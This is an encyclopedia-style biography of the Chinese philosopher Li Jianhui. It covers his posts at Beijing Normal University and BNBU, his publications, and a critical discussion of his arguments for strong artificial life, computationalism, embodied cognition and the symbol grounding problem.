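# Li Jianhui (李建会), philosopher of science at Beijing Normal University

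## Li Jianhui's education, university posts and collaborators

Li Jianhui (李建会), born in 1964, is a Chinese philosopher of science who has taught at Beijing Normal University since 1992. He writes on biology, artificial life, the mind and bioethics. Since December 2016 he has also been academic registrar of a university in Zhuhai, Guangdong, that Beijing Normal founded with Hong Kong Baptist University.

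Li works in the dialectics of nature, a Chinese academic field that takes its name from a work by Friedrich Engels and covers the philosophy, history and social study of science. He specialises in the philosophy of biology, which studies biology's concepts and reasoning, including questions such as what life is and whether evolution has laws or a direction. Much of his early reputation comes from his work on artificial life, a field that builds programs, robots or other systems with the characteristics of living things. This work led him to computationalism, the view that life, mind or the whole world is fundamentally computation. In *Philosophy of Artificial Life*, a blog post summarising his book on the subject, Li (2006) applies this view to the whole universe.

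### Education and posts in Beijing

Li studied philosophy at Jilin University, in north-east China, from 1983 to 1987, then spent three years as a graduate student in the philosophy department of Beijing Normal University. Most of the dates for his career come from Beijing Normal University's *LI Jianhui*, an English curriculum vitae that stops around 2018. *LI Jianhui, Professor* (2024), from the joint university in Zhuhai now known as BNBU, lists a bachelor's degree from Jilin and an MPhil from Beijing Normal.

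His first job, from 1990 to 1992, was as a teaching assistant in the social science department of the Beijing Adult Education College. He returned to Beijing Normal as a lecturer in 1992 and became an associate professor in 1998. He took a doctorate at Peking University's Center for Social Studies of Science from 1999 to 2002, while keeping his post at Beijing Normal.

Author notes at the end of two of his articles in *Twenty-First Century*, a Hong Kong journal, confirm this. The note in *人工生命* ("Artificial Life"; Li 2001) lists him as a doctoral candidate at Peking University and an associate professor at Beijing Normal University. The note in *人工智能的新範式* ("A New Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence"; Li 2003), from August 2003, shows that he had received the doctorate and was still an associate professor. He became a full professor in 2005.

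Li was productive during his doctoral years and the year after. His curriculum vitae lists ten papers from 2003 alone, on topics from the definition of life to the double helix and behaviour-based robots. Beijing Normal University lists his courses as the history of science, introductory philosophy, modern science (mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, ecology and systems theory) and, for graduate students, the dialectics of nature.

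Li directed the university's philosophy of science and technology group from 1999 to 2001 and became vice director of its Institute of History and Philosophy of Science in 2003. He was later vice dean of the philosophy school for two years and deputy director of the graduate school's training office. BNBU gives no dates for these two posts, and the Beijing curriculum vitae omits them.

### Visits abroad

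Li's first long stay abroad was at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, where he was a fellow in the philosophy department on a scholarship from the China Scholarship Council, a government body. The biographies from BNBU and PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, date his invitations abroad from 1996, but his curriculum vitae has him in Wisconsin from March 1997. The later date is safer because the curriculum vitae gives months and repeats the date in its sections on posts, awards and countries visited. The two biographies share almost the same sentence, so they hardly count as independent sources.

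He visited Harvard from November 2001 to April 2002, in the middle of his doctorate. His curriculum vitae is inconsistent about which department he visited. Under posts, it lists the Department of the History of Science, but under awards, it lists a scholarship to visit the Department of Philosophy. He may have applied to one department and worked in the other, but this is unconfirmed.

Li spent the summer of 2005 at the Office for History of Science and Technology at the University of California, Berkeley, staying until September or October (his curriculum vitae gives both months). He spent March to May 2008 in Oxford's philosophy department and June to August at the Needham Research Institute in Cambridge, a centre for the history of science in East Asia.

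Li's last documented visit was to the Netherlands, from May to August 2012. It coincided with a Chinese-Dutch exchange grant on human dignity in bioethics, which he held with Marcus Düwell (misspelled "Dewell" in the curriculum vitae), a philosopher at Utrecht University. The visit may have mattered more than its length suggests, since Li began publishing papers on dignity from a Confucian standpoint four years later.

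### The joint university in Zhuhai

In December 2016 Li became academic registrar of Beijing Normal University-Hong Kong Baptist University United International College (UIC), which the two parent universities had set up in 2005. According to HKBU's *Beijing Normal-Hong Kong Baptist University celebrates 20 years* (2025), it was the first university that institutions from the Chinese mainland and Hong Kong founded together. UIC changed its name in March 2025, as Yu and Deng (2025) announced in *We are now Beijing Normal-Hong Kong Baptist University (BNBU)*, but Li's employer remained the same institution.

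He was still Academic Registrar in April 2026, according to BNBU's list of senior officers (titled *CHEN Zhi, Chair Professor*, after the president's entry at the top). His Chinese title, 教务长, can also mean provost, but BNBU's provost is Patrick Chau, an information systems scholar.

Li gave the clearest account of the registrar's work in a March 2019 talk to a conference on undergraduate teaching in Guangdong. *Implementing Robust Quality Assurance System* (Li, 2019) is the printed version, in Chinese. By then he was also deputy director of the office for research development and knowledge transfer. He explained that a new degree programme has to pass a series of committees inside the college. It then goes to Hong Kong Baptist University's quality assurance committee and senate, and to Beijing Normal for a separate review. It goes last to the Ministry of Education, and can admit students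 only after that. Hong Kong Baptist University awards the degrees, and it inspected the college six times between 2007 and 2017. Once a programme has run for three years, the university also sends external examiners to check teaching materials and marking.

The college had 868 staff at the time, 428 of them teachers, and more than 6,000 students. Li attributed its success largely to this system of checks, pointing out that 811 graduates, about 68% of the 2018 class, had gone on to further study outside the mainland. Teaching in English or families' ability to pay for study abroad could have contributed as much to these figures, and Li, who was speaking as an official of the college, did not try to separate these causes in his talk.

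Li seems to have kept his Beijing chair all along. A March 2018 article, published more than a year after he became registrar, lists his address as Beijing Normal. A later profile from BNBU's institute for advanced study, *Prof. Jianhui Li*, describes him as a doctoral advisor and "second-level professor" at Beijing Normal, the second of four grades of full professor at Chinese universities.

Nor did he stop publishing. PhilPeople has eleven articles and chapters under his name dated from 2018 to 2026, and one more forthcoming.

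### Grants, prizes and learned societies

Li's two largest grants came from the National Social Science Fund of China, the main state funder of the humanities and social sciences. In November 2011 he won a "key programme" grant on the challenges that cognitive science poses to philosophy. In December 2014 he won a "major programme" grant, the higher class of award, on the main problems of the philosophy of biology.

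Smaller grants go back to 2000, and their titles track his publications closely:

| Start of grant | Subject | Later work on the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Selection and the evolution of altruism | Article on Darwin's puzzle of altruism, 2009 |
| 2002 | Life, intelligence and computation | *Towards Computationalism*, 2004 |
| 2003 | Frontiers of the philosophy of life science | *Philosophy of Life Science*, 2006 |
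| 2006 | Contemporary science from the standpoint of ethics | *Companion with Goodness*, 2013 |
| 2011 | Cognitive science and philosophy | Three books on computation and mind, 2016–18 |
| 2014 | Main problems of the philosophy of biology | Articles on life and evolutionary progress, 2018–19 |

The pairings in the last column are inferred from subject and date, because Beijing Normal University lists grants and publications separately. But they help explain why Li, who became known for his work on artificial life, turned to the mind after 2011 and back to biology after 2014.

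According to BNBU, two of his books won Beijing's award for philosophy and social science, and a third won the Ministry of Education's award for university research. BNBU does not name the books or give the years.

His main post in a learned society is chair of the philosophy of biology committee of the Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature. (The society's name is translated into English in different ways, so this post can be mistaken for two.) BNBU also lists him as vice president of a Beijing society for the history and sociology of science and as a distinguished professor at Guangdong Medical University's Life Culture Research Institute. He also serves as an expert for the Marxist Theory Research and Construction Project, a programme of the Communist Party's Publicity Department and the Ministry of Education. From 1993 to 1996, he was a special editor of the *Chinese Philosophical Almanac*.

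### Books and co-authors

Li began with textbooks. In 1993 he and Wang Desheng, with others, published an introduction to the dialectics of nature, which had a second edition in 1997, and the two edited a volume called *What is Science* in the same year. A collection against superstition followed in 1999, with Li as editor. The main books since then, under the English titles that Beijing Normal University uses, are these:

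- 2002: *Being the Friend of Truth*, essays on contemporary science, with notes on his academic visits
- 2004: *Towards Computationalism*, on the philosophy of artificial life
- 2006: *Digital Genesis*, on artificial life as a science
- 2006: *Philosophy of Life Science*, on the philosophy of biology
- 2012: *Computationalism: A New View of World*
- 2013: *Companion with Goodness*, on the ethics of contemporary science
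- 2014: *Philosophy of Science*
- 2016: *Computationalism and Its Main Difficulties*
- 2017: *Formalization of Mind and Its Challenges*, on the philosophy of cognitive science
- 2018: *Transcranial Theory of Cognition*, on the idea that thinking reaches beyond the skull

Li wrote *Digital Genesis* with Zhang Jiang, though the curriculum vitae lists it under Li's name alone. PhilPeople also lists most of his papers without their co-authors, so the public lists understate how often he has collaborated.

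Li's first co-author on an English-language journal article was Hong Fan. Their 2003 article was a history of how Chinese scholars received sociobiology, the evolutionary study of social behaviour. Li also worked with Fu Zheng at least twice. In *灵魂的数学化和心灵的机械化* ("The Mathematisation of the Soul and the Mechanisation of the Mind"), Fu and Li (2013) traced the computational view of mind back to Pythagoras and Plato. In 2015 they published an article in the journal *Zygon* on China's "Qigong fever", the craze for breathing exercises and supposed extrasensory powers.

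Li and Xia Yonghong's *宇宙是一个计算机吗?* ("Is the Universe a Computer?", 2018) examines the claim that the whole universe computes. PhilPeople also lists Xia as Li's co-author on a 2025 article about mind uploading, the proposal to move a person's mind into a machine. Li wrote a 2022 article with Mao Haohao on how symbols inside a machine could come to have meaning.

The "Y. Li" of the bioethics papers is Yaming Li, whose full name appears beside the 2018 article on dignity at birth on PhilArchive's search page *Results for 'Zhengtao Li'*. The companion article on dignity at death, with Y. Li as first author, is presumably by the same person. It is dated 2016 in the curriculum vitae and 2017 on PhilPeople, probably because the journal published it online before printing the issue.

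Li supervises doctorates, so some of these co-authors may have been his students, but their joint papers do not establish this. Fu Zheng had the same college address as Li in 2013, which fits a student, a postdoctoral researcher or a junior colleague equally well. The second address on the 2018 article, apparently Xia's, is South China Normal University in Guangdong.

Li's name is common. In the Latin alphabet, "Li Jianhui" covers several different Chinese names, so the characters 李建会 are more reliable for finding his work, though other people may share them too. PhilPeople appears to have confused him with someone else at least once. His profile lists a 2006 conference paper on parallel algorithms for simulating the motion of molecules, which is unrelated to his other publications. It is harder to tell whether he contributed to a 2016 article on the same profile, which answers Thomas Aquinas's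 cosmological argument with set theory and the *Book of Changes*. The article is missing from his curriculum vitae and unlike his other work, but it is philosophy, so he may have helped write it.

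## The case that artificial life can be real life

Li argues that something people build in a computer could be alive. Philosophers call this view strong artificial life. On the rival view, known as weak artificial life, such systems only simulate living things, as a weather model simulates rain.

His 2001 article in *Twenty-First Century*, subtitled "Towards a New Genesis", is the easiest introduction to the subject, though in it he mainly reports other people's ideas. He made his own argument three years later in the book *Towards Computationalism*.

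### Cellular automata and the edge of chaos

Li begins with reproduction and growth, perhaps the most typical abilities of living things. The mathematician John von Neumann proved that a machine could in principle build a copy of itself, though his design was too complex for any computer of the time to run. His design was a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each in one of a few states, such as on or off. At each step, every cell takes a new state that depends only on its present state and those of its neighbours.

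The most famous example is the game "Life", which John Conway devised at Cambridge in 1970. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. These rules produce patterns that spread, change shape and die out in ways nobody can foresee. With the right starting pattern, the game can also carry out any computation possible on a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape.

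Stephen Wolfram later sorted cellular automata by their behaviour. Some settle into a uniform state, some repeat themselves, some are chaotic, and some produce local structures that last and can move across the grid. Christopher Langton, who organised the first conference on artificial life in 1987, tied these differences to a single number, λ (lambda), the share of entries in an automaton's rule table that leave a cell on. If each cell is either on or off, and its next state depends on its own current state and those of two neighbours, the table has 2³ = 8 entries. If three of them leave the cell on, λ is 3/8.

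When λ is small, the grid freezes into one stable pattern, and when λ is too large, it becomes disordered. In between, local structures and cycles appear. Langton called this region the "edge of chaos" and supposed that life and intelligence began there. Li rightly describes the hypothesis as bold. Automata in this region can support complicated computation, but showing that living things arose in the same way would take a separate argument.

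Li also takes from Langton and the Danish theorist Claus Emmeche the view that life is a process that needs matter, but whose essence lies in its form rather than its material. The rest of his argument depends on this view. If it is right, a biologist could ignore the material and extract the logic that controls life, and anyone who ran the same logic in a different material would have made a different kind of living thing. Carbon-based life on Earth would be only one case of what Langton called "life as it could be".

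### Tierra

Li's main example is Tierra (Spanish for "Earth"), a program that Thomas Ray, a rainforest ecologist at the University of Delaware, wrote in 1990. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) said he wanted to synthesise life instead of simulating it. He counted a system as living if it replicates itself and can undergo open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new forms.

The creatures in Tierra are short programs that share a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote the first one, an 80-instruction program called the ancestor, by hand. It finds its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, reserves that much free memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time and starts the copy running. Each creature gets a slice of processor time in turn, so creatures compete for time as well as space.

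Copying goes wrong about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, which produces the variation that evolution needs. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the "reaper" starts to remove creatures from the head of a queue. Newborn creatures join at the back. A creature moves towards the head when it makes errors, and towards the back when it succeeds with certain difficult instructions.

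Li reports that parasites appeared in Tierra, then parasites on the parasites, and eventually creatures immune to parasites. According to Ray's paper, the first parasite arose from a single flipped bit in instruction 42, which turned the marker for the start of the copying routine into the marker for the creature's end. The creature therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine. But Tierra stops creatures only from overwriting each other, not from running each other's code, so the short offspring could use the copying routine of any complete creature nearby.

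Some creatures of 79 instructions resisted these parasites, but a parasite of 51 instructions overcame this resistance. Ray also found "hyper-parasites". When a parasite borrowed their code, they made it copy them instead of itself.

Li writes that 366 sizes of creature had appeared in this evolution after 5.26 million instructions, and 1,180 after 2.56 billion. The 5.26 million is a mistake, since Ray gives 526 million. It probably came from translation, because Li prints 526萬, and 萬 means ten thousand, not a million. Li also says the burst of new forms took several hours, which fits Ray's number. Ray's bigger computers ran about a million instructions a minute, so 526 million would have taken nearly nine hours and 5.26 million about five minutes.

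Li also writes as if the 366 sizes grew into 1,180, but Ray took the two figures from separate runs. Many of the sizes were rare, with only 93 in the shorter run and 367 in the longer one ever reaching five living individuals. Li sees something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago, but Ray wrote that his work still fell "far short" of it.

Li's conclusion that nearly all the features of natural evolution appeared in Tierra is too generous. Rennard's *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* (2004) cites measurements by Mark Bedau and others on similar programs, and later measurements on Tierra itself, in which adaptation rose for a while and then stagnated. Tierra's creatures are therefore not alive by Ray's own definition.

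Li recognized that a single computer limited what could evolve, and he mentioned Ray's plan to spread Tierra across the internet. According to Rennard, evolution in such a world is also limited because the programmer fixes its "chemistry" in advance, so evolution cannot select a better one. More space would not remove this limit.

Another weakness is that Tierra starts with a handwritten ancestor, so it does not explain the origin of life. Later work has helped with this problem. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes two studies in which self-replicating programs arose without a designer, one by random search and the other among short programs that kept modifying each other.

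### Simulation as experiment, and order without a leader

Li wrote two more articles for the same journal on the methods behind this research. In *計算機仿真實驗* ("Computer Simulation Experiments", 2001), he argues that computers are changing science as Galileo's controlled experiments did. Many systems are too large, dangerous or costly to experiment on, but researchers can experiment on models of them. They can double the carbon dioxide in a model of the atmosphere to see what happens, or raise interest rates by five percentage points in a model of the economy to test a theory about share prices.

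His best example is E-CELL, software from Masaru Tomita's group at Keio University in Japan. The group built a virtual cell that has 127 genes, takes in glucose, makes proteins and gets rid of lactic acid. When the researchers cut off the glucose, the cell's level of ATP, the molecule that carries energy in living cells, rose briefly before it fell. Tomita guessed that the early steps in making ATP also use some up, so stopping them saves ATP while the later steps continue to produce it.

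Li values the result as a guide for experiments on living cells. It would be just as useful a guide if nothing in the computer were alive, so this kind of science needs only weak artificial life. When Li writes that the virtual cell "lives", he puts the word in quotation marks.

The other article, *現代科學中的非中心化思維* ("Decentralised Thinking in Modern Science", 2004), is about the habit of seeing a leader behind all order. Craig Reynolds gave simulated birds three rules: keep a minimum distance from others, match the speed of neighbours and head for the middle of the surrounding group. There is no rule about flocking, yet the birds form a flock, split up to pass an obstacle and join up again. Jean-Louis Deneubourg's simulated termites gather their dead into a single heap by picking up any body they meet and dropping it when they meet another.

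Biologists long believed that slime mould cells gather into a mass because special founder cells signal them to. Evelyn Keller and Lee Segel showed in 1970 that identical cells could gather without founder cells, but their colleagues accepted this only in the 1980s. Li also applies the lesson to economics, and treats central planning as a typical product of the same habit of assuming that order needs a leader.

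These simulations show that flocking is possible without a leader. Li moves rather quickly from this result to the claim that real geese flock without one, which would need to be tested by studying geese.

### From information to living programs

*Towards Computationalism* turns these materials into an argument. Going by Li's English summary, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Self-reproduction has a logic that does not depend on the chemistry of cells.
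2. We should understand life in terms of information.
3. If so, an artificial system with the right organisation is alive, even if it is only software.
4. Such digital life is real, and the virtual world it lives in has the same ontological status as ours, meaning that it exists just as fully.
5. The essence of life is computation. So is the essence of intelligence, and in some sense the whole universe is a huge computational system.

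Von Neumann's proof supports the opening claim well enough, but the definition of life is harder to defend. Li says that if we understand life from an informational perspective, we will support strong artificial life. An opponent can agree with that and still reject the informational perspective.

Li also cannot simply stipulate the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the opposite example. Someone could exclude silicon by defining living things as "carbon-based reproducing entities", but this would not persuade anyone who already thought the definition was wrong.

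According to Rennard, observation alone cannot settle whether artificial life can be real life, because we know only one example of life, the one on Earth, and cannot tell which of its features are essential. This is a difficulty for Li, but no less of one for anyone who insists that life must be carbon-based.

Many researchers resort to a checklist of life's properties. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin proposed one with eight items, including self-reproduction, metabolism, stability and the ability to evolve. Emmeche applied it to Ray's creatures and, by Rennard's account, found that they only partly satisfied three items. The creatures reproduce without using any matter, they are not very stable, and it is doubtful whether moving electrical charges around counts as metabolism.

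Margaret Boden, a British philosopher of cognitive science, pressed this last point in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999). If metabolism means only depending on energy, a running program might qualify. But if it means using energy to build and maintain one's own body, virtual creatures don't qualify, because they have no bodies. Li could answer that metabolism is just the way carbon-based life maintains its organisation, but this assumes the informational definition that Boden challenges.

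Li returned to the problem in two books published in 2006. The title of *Digital Genesis*, written with Zhang Jiang, recalls the "second Genesis" he had seen in Tierra. In *Philosophy of Life Science*, he examines why life is so hard to define and then defends strong artificial life, according to the chapter summary on PhilPeople.

His English papers treat the two topics separately. "On the Possibility of Strong Artificial Life" (2018) takes up the dispute between the strong and weak views, and Li words the strong view so that it covers creatures in "a physical or a virtual environment". In "On the Definition of Life" (2019), he complains that mainstream philosophers of biology have neglected the definition of life, reviews the main proposals and offers "a new information definition of life". Information was still central to his view fifteen years after the book, but he now saw a need to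 argue for the definition at length against its rivals.

### What in the computer would be alive?

Even if Li is right about information, the question remains of which thing in the computer is the organism. Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, put this question to people who hoped to create life by programming alone. He set aside robots and creatures in test tubes and considered every answer he could think of.

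The organism might be an abstract pattern of information, like a program considered apart from all its copies, though such a pattern cannot grow or die because only the copies change. Olson points out that elephants embody patterns of information too, yet the animal, not the pattern, eats 300 pounds of vegetation a day.

Perhaps the organism is an electrical process. If so, an elephant's metabolism should also count as a living thing, and there would be two elephants wherever we thought there was one.

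Or it might inhabit a virtual world separate from ours. Olson compares this with fiction. Tolkien did not bring a planet full of hobbits into existence by writing about one. A program describes its creatures in far more detail than a novel does, but the extra detail does not make the description true of anything.

The remaining candidate is a spidery physical object of metal and silicon inside the machine. It would die when the program stopped, leaving "a wiry corpse". Olson found this view strange but thought it the most defensible of the four.

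Li's summary contains two replies that bear on this, though he does not mention Olson. He says that digital life is undoubtedly real if we look at the processes inside the computer. The processes are real, and Olson agrees that programming produces them, but he doubts that any of them is an organism.

Li also says that computers can create an independent world as real as our own, the picture Olson compares with fiction. The two replies are hard to reconcile, because the processes inside a computer belong to our world and take up space and use electricity in it, whereas the inhabitants of an independent world would not.

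Rennard offers Li some support by arguing that designers control a simulation, whereas the behaviour of an artificial world emerges from its local rules and even its designer cannot predict it. This does not seem enough to make artificial life real, because meteorologists cannot predict everything their models will do either, and the rain in those models is not real rain. Olson quotes much the same objection from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who said that virtual organisms are no more alive than "a virtual furnace is hot".

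Li adds that Gödel's incompleteness theorem does not rule out digital life. Kurt Gödel published the theorem in 1931, showing that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Some philosophers have used it to argue that no machine could match the human mind. In *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Artificial Life*, John Sullins considered a similar argument about life and found that it could not block strong artificial life, specifically in robotics. But he thought that Gödel's belief in the independent reality of mathematics might supply the beginnings of a case against life wholly inside a computer. Li's claim is therefore well supported for robots, but less so for the digital creatures he was defending.

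### The universe as a computation

In the final and largest step of his argument, Li claims that algorithmic rules "in some sense" make up the whole world. He presents this as an extension of sciences such as DNA computing and artificial intelligence, which he says already treat life or intelligence as computation. He needs the qualification "in some sense" because scientists can compute a planet's path without supposing that the planet computes anything.

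Rennard, who is sympathetic to strong artificial life, calls computationalism "a matter of faith". It relies on the physical Church-Turing thesis, the idea that a computer can reproduce any physical process. Nobody has proved that digital machines can do everything that continuous ones can. Some theoretical continuous machines can do more than a Turing machine, though building them seems impossible.

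Measurement will not decide the question either, because however precise it is, a critic can say that a finer measurement would show that nature is continuous, and a believer can say that it would show separate steps. Rennard also mentions a worse danger. If any physical system can count as carrying out any computation, we learn nothing about a system by calling it a computer.

If the whole universe computes, so does a stone, and computation cannot be what distinguishes a living thing from a dead one. Li says that artificial life treats life as "a special algorithm", which is the right kind of answer, but it needs an explanation of what makes the algorithm special. The claim that the universe computes does not help explain this, and strong artificial life could be true without it.

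Li evidently did not think the matter closed. He acknowledged difficulties with computationalism in the title of his 2016 book, *Computationalism and Its Main Difficulties*, and two years later he and Xia Yonghong wrote an article on whether the universe is a computer.

### Conscious artificial life

Li's 2001 article takes its boldest predictions from the roboticist Hans Moravec and from Farmer, a supporter of the field since its beginnings. Moravec expected robots as intelligent as lizards by 2010, then robots on a level with mice and monkeys, and by 2040 freely moving machines as intelligent as people. Farmer imagines conscious beings of the future looking back on our time. He suggests that we may be the first creatures to make our own successors, that they will far exceed us in knowledge and wisdom, and that they may think our greatest achievement was creating them.

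Li is more cautious than Farmer. He accepts that many people will not share Farmer's optimism, and says only that artificial life is bound to make major breakthroughs in the twenty-first century. He adds that it will raise social, moral, philosophical and religious questions. If intelligent artificial life arrives by the middle of the century, he expects a shock like the one Copernicus caused, and he borrows a line from the science writer Mitchell Waldrop about having to reconsider our place in the universe. He is concerned with how human beings would see themselves, and does not discuss whether we would owe anything to the creatures we had made or be to blame if they suffered.

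## Machine intelligence, meaning and the mind

Li came to machine intelligence through artificial life. In August 2003, a year before his book on artificial life, he wrote about Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Brooks thought researchers should start with the intelligence of simple animals and work up to human intelligence.

### Robots without a plan

Most researchers had worked in the opposite direction, breaking a difficult task into smaller ones and storing the knowledge a machine would need for each. Their robots sensed the world, built a model of it, made a plan and only then acted. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and his colleagues at MIT expected to find out within a year how vision works. When they failed, they gave robots a simpler world of toy blocks, but the robots still had trouble recognising the blocks and putting them in the right place.

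Brooks reduced the cycle to two steps, sensing and acting. His robots run layers of simple behaviours side by side, without a central model of the world, and signals from the sensors determine which behaviour takes control. In Allen, the first of these robots, one layer avoided obstacles, another made the robot wander and a third sent it towards distant places. Brooks called the design "subsumption architecture" because one behaviour can subsume, or take over from, another. An engineer can improve such a robot by adding a layer without changing the existing ones.

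Li's best example is Genghis, a six-legged robot that looks like a cockroach. Each leg has its own controller and a few simple rules for moving in different situations, yet the six legs walk in step. Once Genghis could walk, Brooks's group added sensors to measure its body's tilt and the force in its legs. The new behaviours overrode the basic ones only when conditions required it. Genghis could then cross rough ground, climb slopes and clamber over a telephone directory, though nobody had given it specific instructions for any of these. Li concludes that its apparently intelligent behaviour emerged from activities that were not themselves intelligent.

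Critics replied that Brooks had set himself a low target and had merely shown how easy it is to imitate lower animals, which had no bearing on human intelligence. One complained that reflexes can keep a robot from hitting a wall, but that deciding which way to turn at a crossroads takes a higher kind of intelligence. Minsky thought the robots useless because Brooks would not let them use conventional programs to handle abstract categories such as time.

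Brooks took up the challenge with Cog, a robot with a head, arms and a torso but no legs. He reasoned that humanlike intelligence needs a roughly human body, partly because our bodies shape our thoughts and language, and partly because people readily treat a humanlike robot as a partner. But he aimed only for the intelligence of a two-year-old, and Li asks whether he was lowering his standards again.

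Li accepts Brooks's view that the question is empirical. He writes that success would show that the method works and failure would show that it is flawed. The second claim is too simple, because Brooks could have blamed any failure of Cog on weak computers, as Li reports some researchers in the older tradition did with their own failures.

Li also judged that Brooks was ahead in 2003. Part of his evidence was that Brooks had become director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, which is better evidence of Brooks's standing than of his method's merit. Neither camp has won since then. Large language models learn mostly from text, without Brooks's robot bodies or the older tradition's hand-coded knowledge.

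### Thinking beyond the skull

The article on Brooks already contains the idea that intelligence depends on a body and its surroundings as well as on what happens inside the head. Li later took this up as a general theory, which he called the "transcranial" theory in his 2018 book and in a 2019 article, "Transcranial Theory of Mind". He uses the word to mean that the mind reaches beyond the skull, though in English it usually describes ways of stimulating the brain through the skull.

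The theory brings together five descriptions of cognition, which Li calls "4E+S" cognition after their initials. Cognition is *embodied* because it depends on the kind of body a person has, and *embedded* because it relies on the surroundings, as when a cook lays out ingredients in order of use. It is *enacted* when we learn about an object by acting on it, for example by running our fingers along its edges. It is *extended* if a notebook that someone relies on is part of that person's memory. *Situated* is the broadest term and means that thinking depends on its setting.

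In the abstract on PhilPeople, Li presents this approach as a revolution and contrasts it with the traditional computational theory. According to that theory, the mind works by manipulating inner symbols that represent the world, while the body supplies input and carries out orders.

It is less clear how much of that theory must be abandoned. Extended cognition can still be computational, since a brain and a notebook could carry out a computation together. Embodied cognition is harder to reconcile with Li's earlier view that the essence of life lies in its form rather than its material, because if human thought depends on having a human body, running the right program will not produce it.

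However, Li did not give up on artificial life. His article on the possibility of strong artificial life came out in the same year as the book. The two positions are compatible, because a virtual creature might be alive without thinking as we do.

### How a symbol gets its meaning

If intelligence depends on contact with the world, meaning may depend on it too. Li and Mao (2022), in *The Difficulties in Symbol Grounding Problem and the Direction for Solving It*, ask how the symbols inside a machine could mean something to the machine itself, not just to its users. Stevan Harnad gave this "symbol grounding problem" its classic formulation in 1990. He compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more characters the learner cannot read.

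Harnad built on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle imagined following rules for handling Chinese characters so well that outsiders would take him for a Chinese speaker, even though he understood no Chinese.

Harnad's own solution has three stages:

1. *Iconic representations* are copies of what reaches the senses, such as the many shapes that an apple casts on the retina.
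2. *Categorical representations* keep only the features that members of a category share, such as an apple's colour and rough roundness. A neural network could learn to pick these out, and the names of the categories become the machine's basic symbols.
3. *Symbolic representations* combine the basic symbols. A machine that can already recognise horses and stripes could learn "zebra" as "horse" plus "stripes".

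Li and Mao take an objection to this from Taddeo and Floridi's *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, a 2005 review of eight proposed solutions. Taddeo and Floridi require "zero semantical commitment", which means a solution may neither build meanings into the machine nor supply them from outside. Harnad's neural network seems to break this rule. If people train it with examples and corrections, the meanings come from those people. If it learns without corrections, it still needs built-in biases and feature detectors to reach the desired result.

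Another approach lets robots develop a shared vocabulary through guessing games. Paul Vogt, who worked on these games, treats a symbol as something with a form, a meaning and a referent. Taddeo and Floridi answer that a string of signs has meaning only for an interpreter who already understands such signs. The games help robots share words that already have meanings, but do not explain how the first words got theirs. Li and Mao are also dissatisfied with Taddeo and Floridi's own solution, which derives a machine's first meanings from its actions.

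Some philosophers divide the problem into an easy part and a hard part, as David Chalmers did with consciousness. The easy part is to connect symbols with things well enough for a machine to behave correctly, and the hard part is to explain how the symbols could mean anything to it. They leave the hard part to the theory of consciousness.

Li and Mao refuse to make meaning depend on consciousness. They argue that anything about consciousness that present theories cannot explain can be called "hard", so the grounding problem would become unsolvable. This is a good reason to look for another approach, but it does not refute the view that meaning requires consciousness. If that view is right, the grounding problem may be unsolvable.

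Li and Mao give a better answer in the last part of their paper, where they treat grounding as a question about intentionality, the property of being about something. Searle held that some intentionality is intrinsic and that we can understand it only through consciousness. Daniel Dennett argued that intrinsic intentionality does not exist. If he was right, grounding needs nothing that only consciousness could provide.

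They turn instead to theories that explain intentionality through natural processes, particularly those of Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander. On these theories, a state in a frog's brain is about flies because detecting flies is what evolution selected it for. The theories also explain mistakes, since the state is still about flies when the frog snaps at a pellet.

Li and Mao link this idea to evolutionary robotics, in which researchers let controllers vary and keep the ones that perform best. They cite Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada's 1996 experiment with a real robot. Its neural network evolved until the robot could find a battery charger and return to it regularly, using an internal map that nobody had designed. If selection gives a frog's internal states their meaning, it might also give meaning to the robot's.

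But researchers decide what counts as good performance, so strict defenders of zero semantical commitment could say the meaning still comes from outside. Li and Mao could reply that a frog does not choose its own selection pressures either. The reply is fair, but it relaxes the condition they used against Harnad.

Selection also figures in the debate about large language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that these models can represent the world without bodies, because human texts carry information about it and fine-tuning favours internal states that help produce accurate answers. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with them about which kind of grounding matters but maintains that the problem is still unsolved.

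### The reviews of the grounding paper

The journal *Philosophies* published the reviewers' reports and some of the authors' replies alongside the paper. Of the three reviewers who read the first version, one called it a fine article by the standards of the field, but regretted that Li and Mao ignored how feeling grows out of an organism's struggle to stay alive. Another found only a "fairly superficially written literature review" and could not see how to make it publishable. The third praised the summaries of difficult papers but said the article lacked critical discussion and any proposal of the authors' own.

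The harshest reviewer also said that the authors had accused Harnad of a contradiction he never committed, between saying that people program artificial intelligence and saying that programs have intrinsic intentionality. These claims conflict only if nothing programmed can have meanings of its own, which Harnad does not accept and his opponents would have to prove. The reviewer added that human DNA may be a kind of program too, yet Searle credits human beings with intrinsic intentionality.

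Li and Mao kept a section called "Harnad's Paradox" in the published version, quoting Harnad from different years. In 1990 he wrote that if a system passed certain behavioural tests, its symbols would have meanings of their own. In 2007 he wrote that even a robot that passed a Turing test might have symbols that were grounded but meaningless. But he had already said in 1993 that this was logically possible and he was only betting against it. This looks more like growing caution than a paradox, so the reviewer was probably right.

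Other criticisms seem to have had more effect. In the first version, Li and Mao named two promising theories, one that explains content by links to the outside world and one that derives it from conscious experience. Evolutionary robotics seems to have replaced the conscious-experience theory. The harsh reviewer had also told them to take Millikan's tradition seriously, and the published paper relies on it.

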